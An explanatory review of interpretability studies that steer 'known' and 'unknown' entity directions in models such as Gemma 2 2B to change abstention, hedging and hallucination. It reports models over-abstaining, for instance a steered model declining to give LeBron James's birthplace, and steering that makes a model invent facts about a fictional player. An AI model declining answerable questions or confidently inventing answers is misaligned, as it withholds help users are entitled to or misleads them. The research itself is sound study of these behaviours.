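# Steering "known" and "unknown" features in language models: effects on abstention, hedging and hallucination

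## What is being changed, and how the effect is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They can produce a fluent answer whether or not they learned the relevant facts in training. Suppose someone asks a model for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a basketball player researchers made up. The model may *abstain*, declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge, for example by replying that it has no information about him. This differs from a *safety refusal*, in which a model declines a harmful request. The model may also *hedge*, giving an answer in words that express doubt ("possibly 1988"), or *hallucinate*, confidently stating a false or invented date.

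Researchers have tried to change whether a model abstains, hedges or hallucinates by editing the numbers it computes while answering, without changing the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, about Wilson Brown, and it declined to answer. When they strengthened an internal signal that normally accompanies names the model recognises, it made up an answer. The signal can therefore change the reply, but it is harder to tell whether the model relies on it when nobody interferes. That depends on exactly what the edit does and how one counts the outcome.

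### The residual stream and its directions

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers that read from and add to a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines its value after a given layer as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to that point. Attention blocks carry information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. In Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers, the vector has 2,560 numbers. Later layers read the running total, so an edit at one layer can affect all the computation after it.

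A *direction* is a vector in this space along which some property seems to vary, such as "this name is unknown". The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, paired questions that share a template and differ in one slot, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the nonexistent *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged the vectors at the last token over 64 questions of each kind, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. The result reflects any difference between the two sets, so if the fictional titles were also longer, the direction would partly encode length. Directions from matched pairs changed abstention more than directions from two unrelated sets of questions.

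Researchers can read a direction or push along it, and a direction that is good for reading can be less effective for pushing. Reading it means taking the dot product d·r of the direction d with the residual vector r, which gives a single number. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best distinguished true answers from false ones moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in averages did, when both edits disturbed unrelated text equally.

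Subtracting averages requires the researcher to decide in advance what to contrast. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the residual vector r into a longer list of activations a, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation r̂:

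a = JumpReLU(rE + b)

r̂ = aD + b′

Here E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and b′ are constant vectors, and JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are. Training minimises

‖r − r̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second counts the nonzero entries of a. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up in order to use fewer entries. Each entry of the dictionary is a *latent* (many papers say "feature"). It has an activation, which changes from input to input, and a fixed direction, which is its row of D. Nothing in the training tells a latent what to stand for. Researchers attach a meaning afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which it is active, and "unknown entity" is a label of this sort.

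### Adding, setting and removing

*Steering* adds a multiple α of a direction d to the residual stream while the model runs:

r′ = r + αd

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the size of α. Let r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let d = (1, 0). Adding 10 units along d gives (13, 4). The second number is still 4, but it is no longer the larger part of the vector, and the angle between the vector and d has dropped from 53 degrees to 17. Most current models also rescale the vector to a standard length before a block processes it. Rescaled to length 1, the vector has a second number of 0.80 before the edit and 0.29 after it. An edit twice as long as the original vector therefore makes the original content a much smaller share of the result, though it erases none of it. Ferrando and colleagues used about this strength, with α from 400 to 550, roughly double the length of the residual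 vector at those layers.

An SAE latent's encoder reads along one vector and its decoder writes along another, so the amount added and the change in the encoder's reading can differ. Che and Li (*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, 2026) calculated that, for the unknown-entity latent that Ferrando and colleagues steered, adding 400 units along the decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by only about 113. To bring a latent to a particular value, researchers have to correct for this. Some clamp the latent instead of choosing an α, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes. They fix its activation at a chosen value and pass the result to the rest of the model.

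The same can be done with a plain direction. For a d of length 1, the edit

r′ = r + (q − d·r)d

replaces whatever the vector had along d with the value q and leaves the rest alone. If another question produces a reading of 5, one can copy that value into the example above and get (5, 4), a far gentler change than (13, 4). Setting q to zero gives (0, 4). This is *ablation*, the removal of the direction from the model's activations.

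One can also ablate a direction by editing the weights. For each matrix W that writes into the residual stream, this means subtracting the part that points along d (W′ = W − Wdᵀd, with d as a row vector). After that, no block can write along d at any layer or token. The effect of ablation depends heavily on how many layers and tokens it covers. Che and Li fitted a direction for refusing when the prompt tells the model to refuse. Zeroing it at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, compared with 45 when it was removed at every layer and token, so a weak effect at one layer and token is poor evidence that a direction is unimportant.

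### What counts as declining

An edit may reduce hallucination by making a model answer correctly, hedge, abstain or produce gibberish more often. A count of false answers alone cannot distinguish these outcomes. Ferrando and colleagues printed Gemma's replies to a question about where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, as they steered it more strongly toward "unknown". Without steering, it answered Berlin. At a steering strength of α = 200, it wrote that it had no access to such personal details. At 500, it wrote that the question seemed to be about a professional soccer player, without giving a birthplace or admitting that it didn't know. By 800, stray characters had appeared and the name had become "Barnhart".

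Hedged replies cause the most trouble because researchers disagree on how to classify them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing when models decline to answer, defines abstention to include replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats, whereas Che and Li count a hedged answer as an answer. "I think he was born in 1988, but I'm not certain" could therefore be an abstention in one study and a hallucination in the other. An edit that only made a model more tentative would look like a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

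The simplest way to score replies is string matching, which looks for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". It can undercount or overcount abstentions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of safety refusals, compares a keyword scorer with an independent judge on 160 replies. Of the replies the scorer flagged, 97.9% were refusals, but it caught only 57.5% of all refusals, because many replies declined in other words. At the two strongest steering settings, the scorer and the judge agreed on just 60% and 50% of replies, as the text broke down into repetition. Che and Li found the opposite error, overcounting, when they rescored 400 replies about unknown entities. Without steering, string matching counted 130 abstentions and a model judge counted 132. With steering, the counts were 369 and 316. Switching from string matching to the judge therefore reduces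 the measured effect from 60 percentage points to 46, almost entirely because the two disagree on steered replies.

Most recent studies use a second language model as the judge. Che and Li give their judge the question, a reference answer and the reply, without indicating whether the model was edited, and the judge assigns one of six labels. They checked it against two people who labelled 574 replies. Its balanced accuracy for abstention (the average of its accuracy on abstentions and on everything else) was 0.94, while the two people agreed with each other on 89% of the six-way labels. Kirichenko and colleagues report that their smaller judge had 88% accuracy against human labels. These judges are reliable enough for measuring effects of 40 points, but much less reliable for effects of 2 or 3 points.

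A judge that checks only for abstention will also miss other damage from steering. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that their judge checks neither correctness nor fluency, though they mark the settings where more than 10% of replies collapsed, for example into repeated tokens. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives the judge a separate "Invalid" label for replies that loop, make no sense or contribute nothing relevant. Telling correct answers from hallucinations also requires a list of accepted answers, which Sadeghi and Becker use to sort replies into correct, wrong and abstained.

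### Declining the right questions

The most common mistake in reading these experiments is to look only at the questions the model should decline, and even a perfect scorer would not prevent it. Itai and colleagues define the *abstention rate* as the share of questions calling for abstention that the model declines, and the *over-abstention rate* as the share of answerable questions that it declines.

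In a hypothetical test, a model gets 100 questions about known entities and 100 about unknown ones. Before any edit, it declines 5 of the known-entity questions and 30 of the unknown-entity questions. Edit A raises these numbers to 10 and 80, and edit B raises them to 78 and 80.

| | Unknown declined | Known declined | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30 | 5 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Edit A | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
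| Edit B | 80 | 78 | 0.07 | −0.81 |

Only edit A made the model more *selective*, meaning that it abstained on questions it would get wrong and answered those it would get right. Under edit B the model declined nearly every question, and about half of its abstentions (78 of 158) were on questions it could have answered correctly. The two edits would get the same score in a study that reported only the unknown questions.

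The last two columns come from signal-detection theory, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to the decision of when a model should act. Let H be the abstention rate and FA the over-abstention rate, and let z be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart. The criterion, c, measures its reluctance to decline, so a lower value means it declines more readily. The formulas are approximate because they assume that the underlying evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread, but they give a useful benchmark. If an edit only made the model more willing to decline and left d′ at 1.12, a model that declined 80 unknown questions would also decline 39 known ones. Edit A does much better than this benchmark, while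 Edit B does much worse because it destroys a distinction the model was already making.

Real edits often come closer to the benchmark than edit A does. When Dong and colleagues steered Mistral-Small-24B toward using a tool, its rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55% and its accuracy fell by 3 points. They had chosen steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so d′ was stable partly by design. But when they then trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, the models' criterion also shifted without a significant change in sensitivity. Safety refusals behave similarly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in parallel until both were close to their ceiling. Prompts can cause the same problem as internal edits. In *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions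 about images, a prompt encouraging abstention improved results on unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply.

Known and unknown names are also an imperfect stand-in for whether a model knows the answer, since it can recognise a player and still get his birthplace wrong. Sadeghi and Becker instead sorted questions by the model's own behaviour, using one standard answer and five random samples for each question. Among questions where all six answers were wrong, they called an error uncertain if the standard answer recurred in at most two samples and confident if it recurred in at least four. Steering toward "unknown" raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44, 30 and 18 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. A random direction that disturbed unrelated text by the same amount added 7, 9 and 1 points. The edit was selective, since only 7, 3 and 1 points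 of correct answers were lost to abstention. But it raised abstention on confident errors by only 5, 4 and 2 points, about as much as for correct answers.

### What a successful edit could mean

If an edit selectively raises abstention, the signal it acts on may control the decision to answer. If so, copying the signal's value from a question about an unfamiliar name into one about a familiar name should make the model decline, and removing the signal should make the model stop declining.

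Alternatively, the signal may track only *familiarity*, meaning whether the model recognizes a name, while other parts of the computation determine whether it answers. The signal would then separate known from unknown names very well, but changing it within its normal range would barely affect how often the model abstains.

The edit may also work by a route the model does not normally use. Che and Li point out that a large push can affect any later computation that is sensitive to the direction, including computations that ordinary variation in the signal never triggers. In that case, the effect would appear only when the signal is pushed beyond its *natural range*, the values it takes on unedited inputs. This can happen with a signal that tracks only familiarity, so the second and third possibilities often occur together. Because all the possibilities are consistent with a hard push making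 a model decline, telling them apart requires smaller edits, copying values from one question to another, and removing the signal.

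## Entity-recognition latents in Gemma 2

This line of work starts with a study that Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda posted in November 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Earlier research on how language models recall facts had mostly looked at facts the models knew. Ferrando and his colleagues wanted to know what happens when a model doesn't know the fact. They searched the SAEs for Gemma 2 for latents that respond to names the model recognises, or to names it doesn't, then steered with the best of each kind to see how often the model declined to answer.

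### Sorting names into known and unknown

The names came from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, each with a few attributes. Players had a birthplace, a birth date and teams, and films had six attributes, including director, cast and running time. The researchers turned these into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B complete them. Base models are trained only to continue text and have not had the further training, called fine-tuning, that turns a model into a chatbot.

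An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer. They judged answers by fuzzy string matching, which accepts small differences in spelling. They used half of the entities to find latents, 10% to tune settings and the remaining 40% to test the results.

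The labels are rough. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may guess some attributes correctly without any knowledge of the entity, or have knowledge of the entity but not of the listed attributes. The two right answers needed for a "known" label are also easier to get for a film, which has six attributes, than for a player, which has three. And because each label applies to a whole name, a film counts as "known" if Gemma can give its director and release date, even if it cannot name the screenwriter.

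### Choosing the latents

The researchers read the residual stream at the last token of each name, because by the middle layers the model has gathered information about the whole name there. To break the vector into latents they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 base models. For each latent they computed how often it was active (above zero) on known entities and on unknown ones, and took the difference:

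s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

Here f_known and f_unknown are the shares of known-entity and unknown-entity prompts on which the latent fires, and s is its *separation score*. A latent that fires on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones has an unknown separation score of 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. The score does not depend on how strongly the latent fires, so an activation of 0.1 counts as much as one of 30.

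The best scores in Gemma 2 2B rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four entity types were also in the middle layers. Latents in earlier layers were more specialised and separated known from unknown entities less well.

A latent that works only for players might be detecting something narrow, such as unusual surnames. To avoid this, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four types and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest:

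unknown-entity latent = argmax over latents of (min over types of s_unknown)

They chose the known-entity latent in the same way, using s_known. Suppose one latent scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities, and another scores 0.5 on all four. They would choose the second, despite its lower average. The researchers also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, because a latent that fires so often is unlikely to be specific to names.

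In Gemma 2 2B, the rule selected latent 7957 at layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 at layer 15 for unknown ones. The known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine", so an extra letter or a changed word can switch which latent fires. The researchers also printed both latents' activations on 40 sentences written by a language model, half about real things such as Dropbox and the Acropolis and half about invented ones such as the "Zanthar civilization". They took the activations as a sign that the latents generalise beyond the four types, but gave no counts.

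The unknown-entity latent is less selective than Ferrando and colleagues suggest when they describe the latents as firing "almost exclusively" on one kind of entity. In 2026, Che and Li tested both latents on 800 held-out entities and found an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher reading to a random example of its target than to a random example of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unknown-entity latent is therefore the weaker detector, although it has the larger effect on abstention.

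### New songs and predictable words

To check the latents on names that should not appear in the models' training data, the researchers collected 283 titles of songs released after the training cutoff. They included Llama 3.1 8B in this check, an open Meta model in which they had found latents by the same method.

| Share of new songs on which the latent fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
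|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

All three models show the expected pattern, but the unknown-entity latents fail to activate on many songs. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent. Some of these may not be real failures, since song titles often reuse common phrases or the titles of older songs, and the researchers acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data. Still, if Gemma declines to answer a question about a new song and the unknown-entity latent does not activate, something else must cause the refusal.

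Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents merely track how predictable the text is. The token "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry", while the end of an unfamiliar title is not, so a latent that responded only to surprising tokens would look like an unknown-entity detector. Using ordinary web text, they correlated each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the token that actually came next. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent. The highest value in the other two models was 0.062.

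The low correlation between the latents' activity and token predictability is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. In Gemma 2 2B, the latents are active on only 0.6% and 0.5% of tokens, and a signal that is nearly always zero cannot correlate strongly with something that varies on every token. If a latent fired on 0.5% of tokens, and those tokens were on average half a standard deviation less predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about −0.035. Tokens on which the unknown-entity latents fire did tend to be less predictable, though the researchers called the difference modest. Comparing known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable would be a better test. The results do rule out the simplest version of the concern, that the latents are general detectors of surprising text, because they do not fire on the vast majority of surprising tokens.

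### Steering the chat model

For the main experiment, the researchers switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had fine-tuned partly on examples of declining to answer, to reduce hallucination. They turned the unfinished sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and used a sample of 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered with the latents' decoder directions at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They chose the strength (the α of 400 to 550 given earlier) using separate validation questions.

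Without steering, the model declined some questions of every type. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention to nearly 100% for players, films, cities and songs. It also made the model decline at least one question about a very familiar name. When asked where LeBron James was born, the unedited model answered Akron, Ohio, while the steered model replied that it could not provide real-time information, "including personal details like birthplaces".

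Steering with the known-entity latent had a much smaller effect. The paper's first version (November 2024) described it as reducing abstention for three of the four entity types, while the revised version (February 2025) says only that it "slightly reduces refusal rates". The study's best-known result, that steering can make a model hallucinate about someone it would otherwise decline to discuss, comes from this weaker intervention and rests largely on the example of Wilson Brown. When steered with the known-entity latent, Gemma called him a professional baseball player and gave his birth date as August 1, 1994.

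The asymmetry bears on whether these latents control the model's decision to answer. If the model decided by weighing a "known" signal against an "unknown" one, steering toward "known" with a vector twice the length of the residual vector should usually have made it answer. The unknown-entity latent may stay active and outweigh the push, or the model may decline for reasons that have little to do with whether it recognises the name. The steering results do not distinguish between these explanations.

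As a control, the researchers steered with 10 randomly chosen latents at the same layers and strengths. This shows how much of an effect comes from the size of the intervention alone, but not whether the chosen latent differs from related ones. For example, a latent for undisclosed information might make the model decline to answer just as often.

### Removing the unknown direction

The researchers also removed the unknown-entity latent's direction from the model's weights, a step they call *weight orthogonalisation*, to see how the model behaves without the signal that steering strengthens. The edited model declined far fewer questions about unknown entities, and the researchers concluded that the direction "plays a crucial role" in abstention.

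This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction, because the edit doesn't push anything to an extreme value. But it is hard to say where the model uses it. The edit applies to every layer and every token, including those of the reply, so it would also interfere with a later step that turns a decision to decline into words. It also removes part of other latents' output, because an SAE has many more latents than the residual stream has dimensions and their directions overlap. The comparison did not include a model with a random direction removed, which would have shown how much removing any direction reduces abstention.

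The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unedited chat model already declined most questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so the researchers added questions about known entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Llama decline more often, and removing its direction made it decline less often. Steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce abstention. Across models, adding or removing the "unknown" direction therefore changes how often the model declines, while adding the "known" direction has little or no effect on abstention.

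### How the latent could affect recall

Ferrando and colleagues based their proposed mechanism on a 2023 account by Nanda and other researchers of how models retrieve facts. In that account, early attention blocks collect the parts of a name at its last token. Later attention heads (the separate units in an attention block) then copy relevant attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

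To check that Gemma 2 works this way, they used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. They ran the model on a prompt about a known entity, such as "LeBron James joined the", and on a matching one about an unknown entity, "Wilson Brown joined the". They then copied the residual vector at "James" into the second run and let the model continue. Say the model predicts "Lakers" for James and "Warriors" for Brown. The measure is

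recovered share = [logit(Lakers) − logit(Warriors)] after the copy ÷ the same difference in the James run

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. A value of 1 means that the copied vector is enough to restore the original preference. By repeating this at each layer, token and head, the researchers found the expected route, from the last token of the name to a few heads that read from it. Two of these in Gemma 2 2B are head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, their output promotes words such as "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA". For the German city of Detmold it promotes "Westfalen" and "Germany".

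These heads pay more attention to the name when the entity is known. The amount of attention that the end of the prompt pays to token j is

w_j = exp(q·k_j / √m) ÷ Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √m)

where the query q comes from the end of the prompt, the key k_j comes from the residual vector at token j, and m is the length of both vectors. Steering at the name changes the name's key and so its share of attention. The exponential makes this share sensitive to small changes. If a name has half of a head's attention and steering lowers its score (q·k_j / √m) by 2, its share drops to about 12%. The head then copies much less information about the entity.

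As the researchers predicted, steering with the unknown-entity latent lowered attention to the name, even when the entity was known, and steering with the known-entity latent raised it. The effect was largest in the heads that extract attributes. The researchers compared each latent with 10 random ones on 100 prompts and counted how many it significantly outdid in raising or lowering average attention.

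| Model | Known latent raises attention | Unknown latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The researchers measured these changes in Gemma at α = 100, a quarter or less of the strength they used to change abstention. This raises the reading of the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B by about 28, according to Che and Li's conversion. The highest reading Che and Li recorded on 400 unedited questions about unknown entities was 32. The attention effect therefore appears at values much closer to the latent's normal range, which makes it some of the better evidence in the study that later layers respond to this direction in normal use.

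The evidence linking attention to abstention is weaker. In Gemma 2 9B, nine of the 10 random latents lowered attention at least as much as the top unknown-entity latent did, yet steering with that latent still raised abstention somewhat. The second-best unknown-entity latent lowered attention more than nine of the 10 random latents did. So either the stronger steering used for abstention affects attention in a way that α = 100 does not, or the top latent makes the model decline by some other route. The researchers did not restore normal attention during steering to test whether the model would answer again.

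Reduced attention to the name also does not fully explain abstention. It would explain why the model fails to retrieve a fact, but a model that fails to retrieve a fact can still make one up. The base model routinely did this, since unknown entities are defined as those for which it got every attribute wrong, and the unknown-entity latent was often active on those prompts. If the latent leads the chat model to abstain, fine-tuning must have added or strengthened a step that turns failed recall into declining to answer. The attention measurements do not show what that step is.

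### Asking the model whether it knows

A model might use a signal to decide whether to answer without being able to report on it. To test this, the researchers asked the model, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." They measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", with and without steering at the name, and used a random latent at the same strength as a control.

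Without steering, Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "Yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent shifted the model away from "Yes" for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent shifted it further toward "Yes" for unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues say the latents affect expressed uncertainty, "although slightly", and they saw a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

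The paper reports a shift in a score but not how many answers changed from yes to no. The shift suggests that the latents affect the model's direct answers about what it knows, but only weakly. The initial lean toward "Yes" is arguably more interesting. The chat model declines some questions about unknown entities, yet it tends to favour "Yes" when asked whether it knows such an entity, so its direct report is a poor guide to whether it will decline.

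### A latent that predicts errors

The entity latents respond to a name, possibly before the model has processed what is being asked about it. The researchers also looked for a signal at the end of the question, where the model could take both into account. They used chat models, dropped every question the model declined, and compared the questions it answered correctly with those it answered incorrectly. They took the reading from one of the tokens that introduce the model's reply, just before it begins to answer.

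Here they compared how strongly each latent fired, using a t-statistic:

t = (μ_correct − μ_error) ÷ √(σ²_correct / n_correct + σ²_error / n_error)

where μ is the latent's mean activation before correct or wrong answers, σ² its variance and n the number of answers. Dividing by the square root keeps a latent with erratic activations from looking good by chance. As before, they picked the latent whose worst result across entity types was best.

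The main result comes from Gemma 2B, a first-generation model, rather than the Gemma 2 2B used in the steering experiments. The researchers needed an SAE trained on a chat model, and Gemma Scope had none for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A latent at layer 13 of 18 in Gemma 2B predicted errors on questions about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 73.2%. They left out players because the model declined nearly all questions about them. On web text, the latent fires on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a game whose platforms are "TBA". The researchers also found latents with a similar separation in Gemma 2 9B.

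An AUROC of 73.2% means that in a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the latent is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. The latent therefore gives a useful signal of likely error even on questions the model answered. But many errors come with low activation and many correct answers with high activation, so a rule that made the model decline whenever the latent was active would also block many correct answers. The researchers measured this latent but did not steer with it, so the study leaves open whether strengthening it would have made the model decline.

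### What the design leaves open

The study's biggest omission is that it reports abstention rates for Gemma 2 2B only on unknown entities. Its only evidence on known ones is the LeBron James example, in which the steered model declined to answer a question that a user would want answered. Nearly 100% abstention on unknown entities could therefore come with high over-abstention on known ones, as in the earlier hypothetical edit that made a model decline almost everything. This doesn't undermine the claim that the direction can cause abstention, but the experiment provides no evidence that steering helps the model abstain on the right questions.

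Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by string matching, which adds error. In one of their examples, Gemma, steered at α = 400, replied that it couldn't find any information about a player named Leo Barnhorst. This is an abstention, but string matching counts it only if the list of phrases contains a match. Under steering, string matching appears to overcount abstentions more often than it misses them, since the model judge in Che and Li's repeat of the experiment counted fewer. Steering still more than doubled abstention by the judge's count, so the effect is real, though smaller than the reported "almost 100%".

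The study measured how often the model declined to answer, not how often it hallucinated, and treated a drop in refusals as a move toward hallucination. Some of the new replies may have been correct, since the labels are noisy, and others may have been evasive or declined in words that the string matcher missed. The Wilson Brown reply shows that a steered model can hallucinate where it had abstained, but not how often this happens. It cannot have happened often with the known-entity latent, which barely changed abstention.

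The move from base model to chat model also complicates the interpretation. The latents and the labels both came from the base model, and fine-tuning may have changed which facts the model will state. Ferrando and colleagues see the transfer as a strength. The direction exists before the model learns to abstain and changes abstention afterwards, which suggests to them that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. This hypothesis is reasonable, and the weight ablation gives it some support. But the two models share most of what they learned, so many base-model directions should have some effect in the chat model. The chat model could instead have learned a separate trigger for declining to answer, which a large enough push along the unknown-entity direction happens to set off.

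The wording of the broader claim has varied with these doubts. In the 2024 version, the results suggest that models "can have self-knowledge", and in the 2025 version, that they "might". The abstract on the conference page uses the stronger word "shows". The cautious wording fits the evidence best, because recognising a name is a limited form of self-knowledge when the model may still lack the fact in question.

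The largest doubt about mechanism comes from the strength of the steering. Che and Li found that steering at α = 400 raised the median value of the unknown-entity latent to 118, nearly four times the highest value they had seen without steering. The abstention results therefore provide little evidence about the latent's influence at its normal values.

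## Testing the same latents at values they naturally take

In October 2026, Che and Li tested whether the model relies on the two Gemma latents when nobody is steering it. They kept the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and the published entity labels. They mostly set each latent to values they had recorded on ordinary questions, rather than adding a fixed, large amount of its direction.

### Four claims about a latent

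Calling latent 11898 an "unknown-entity latent" can mean several things. Che and Li separate four claims:

- *Association*: the latent takes different values on questions about known and unknown entities.
- *Control*: changing the latent changes how often the model abstains.
- *Sufficiency*: giving the latent the value it has on an unknown-entity question makes the model abstain on a known-entity question.
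- *Use*: when the model abstains on an unknown-entity question, it does so partly because of the latent's value.

A latent can be associated with a behavior without controlling it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes how a higher score on the statistics that researchers use to pick latents need not mean a larger effect when someone edits the latent. Even when a large edit does change the behavior, it may do so through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

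Whether such signals govern the decision to answer depends mainly on two things: whether they are sufficient to change that decision, and whether the model uses them to make it. Che and Li tested both using only values they had seen on unedited questions.

### The steering effect, repeated

The first step was to check that the published effect was real. On 400 questions about unknown entities, 100 for each entity type, steering at α = 400 from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt raised abstention from 132 questions (33.0%) to 316 (79.0%). The original string-matching rule, which overcounts abstentions under steering, gives a steered rate of 92.3%.

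The increase ranged from 42 points for songs to 52 for films. Every kind of abstention that the judge distinguished became more common. For example, replies that rejected the entity or the premise of the question rose from 43 to 105, and replies that admitted a lack of knowledge rose from 52 to 116. So steering did more than make the model repeat one stock phrase. In 13 cases, steering instead led the model to answer a question it had previously declined.

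This result confirms that the latents control abstention. It doesn't show whether the effect is selective, because it gives abstention rates only for unknown-entity questions, as did the original Gemma 2 2B experiment by Ferrando and colleagues.

### Ordinary and extreme values

The next experiment held everything fixed except the latent's value. Let p(r) be the encoder's reading of the latent before the threshold, d the decoder direction, and g the amount by which the reading rises for each unit of d. To bring the reading to a chosen value z, Che and Li used the edit

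r′ = r + ((z − p(r)) ÷ g) d

For the unknown-entity latent, g is about 0.285. They made this edit only at the last token of the entity's name, on 400 new questions about unknown entities.

The test used two values for the latent. The natural one, 15.5, was the 95th percentile of the latent's values on a separate set of 88 questions. The extreme one, 117.8, was the value that the published steering produces at that token. The latent's value on a typical question is 4.8, so reaching the natural value takes about 38 units of d and reaching the extreme one takes about 397, close to the 400 units used in the published steering.

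| Value at the name's last token | Abstentions out of 400 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 (37.0%) | |
| Natural, 15.5 | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| Extreme, 117.8 | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 |

The interval for the natural value includes zero. The extreme value produced 10.5 points more abstention than the natural one, with an interval of 6.4 to 14.6.

Setting the latent to its natural value raised a typical reading by nearly 11 units, which is large compared with the average gap of 4.6 between matched known and unknown entities. However, these questions were already about unknown entities, so some of the latent's signal was present before the edit.

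Che and Li conclude that abstention increases only when the latent leaves its natural range, but their figures also fit a straight line. The extreme value was about 112 units above a typical reading and raised abstention by 12.0 points, or 0.11 points per unit. At that rate, the natural value would add 1.1 points, well within the measured interval. The effect per unit could therefore be tiny everywhere, and this experiment gives no particular sign that a dormant pathway switches on outside the natural range. Either way, ordinary variation in the latent at this token would explain little of the model's abstention.

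The published steering added 46.0 points, while setting the latent to an extreme value at only the name's last token added 12.0, although the latent's value at that token was nearly the same in both experiments. About 34 points, or three quarters of the published effect, may therefore come from editing the later tokens. This is an inference, because Che and Li did not steer the later tokens alone, and the two experiments used different samples from the same pool of questions, with baselines 4 points apart.

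If the inference is right, most of the published effect has little to do with how the model processes names. Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent for its behaviour at the end of a name, but the later tokens include those that mark the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. Adding a vector twice as long as the residual vector at those tokens could make the model decline to answer without involving entity recognition.

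### One game, two names

Che and Li tested the known-entity latent with a natural change to the question, replacing an entity's common name with a rare alias. For example, a model may recognise the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" but not its alias "BFP4F". They asked 500 pairs of questions that differed only in the name used. They scored correct answers, not abstentions, by string matching against a list of accepted answers.

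The common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8), and the known-entity latent. Copying only the latent's common-name value into the rare-name question did not recover the gain, changing accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). Copying the full residual vector at the same layer and token raised accuracy by 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). The information that improves the answer is therefore available at that location, but the latent's value alone does not supply it.

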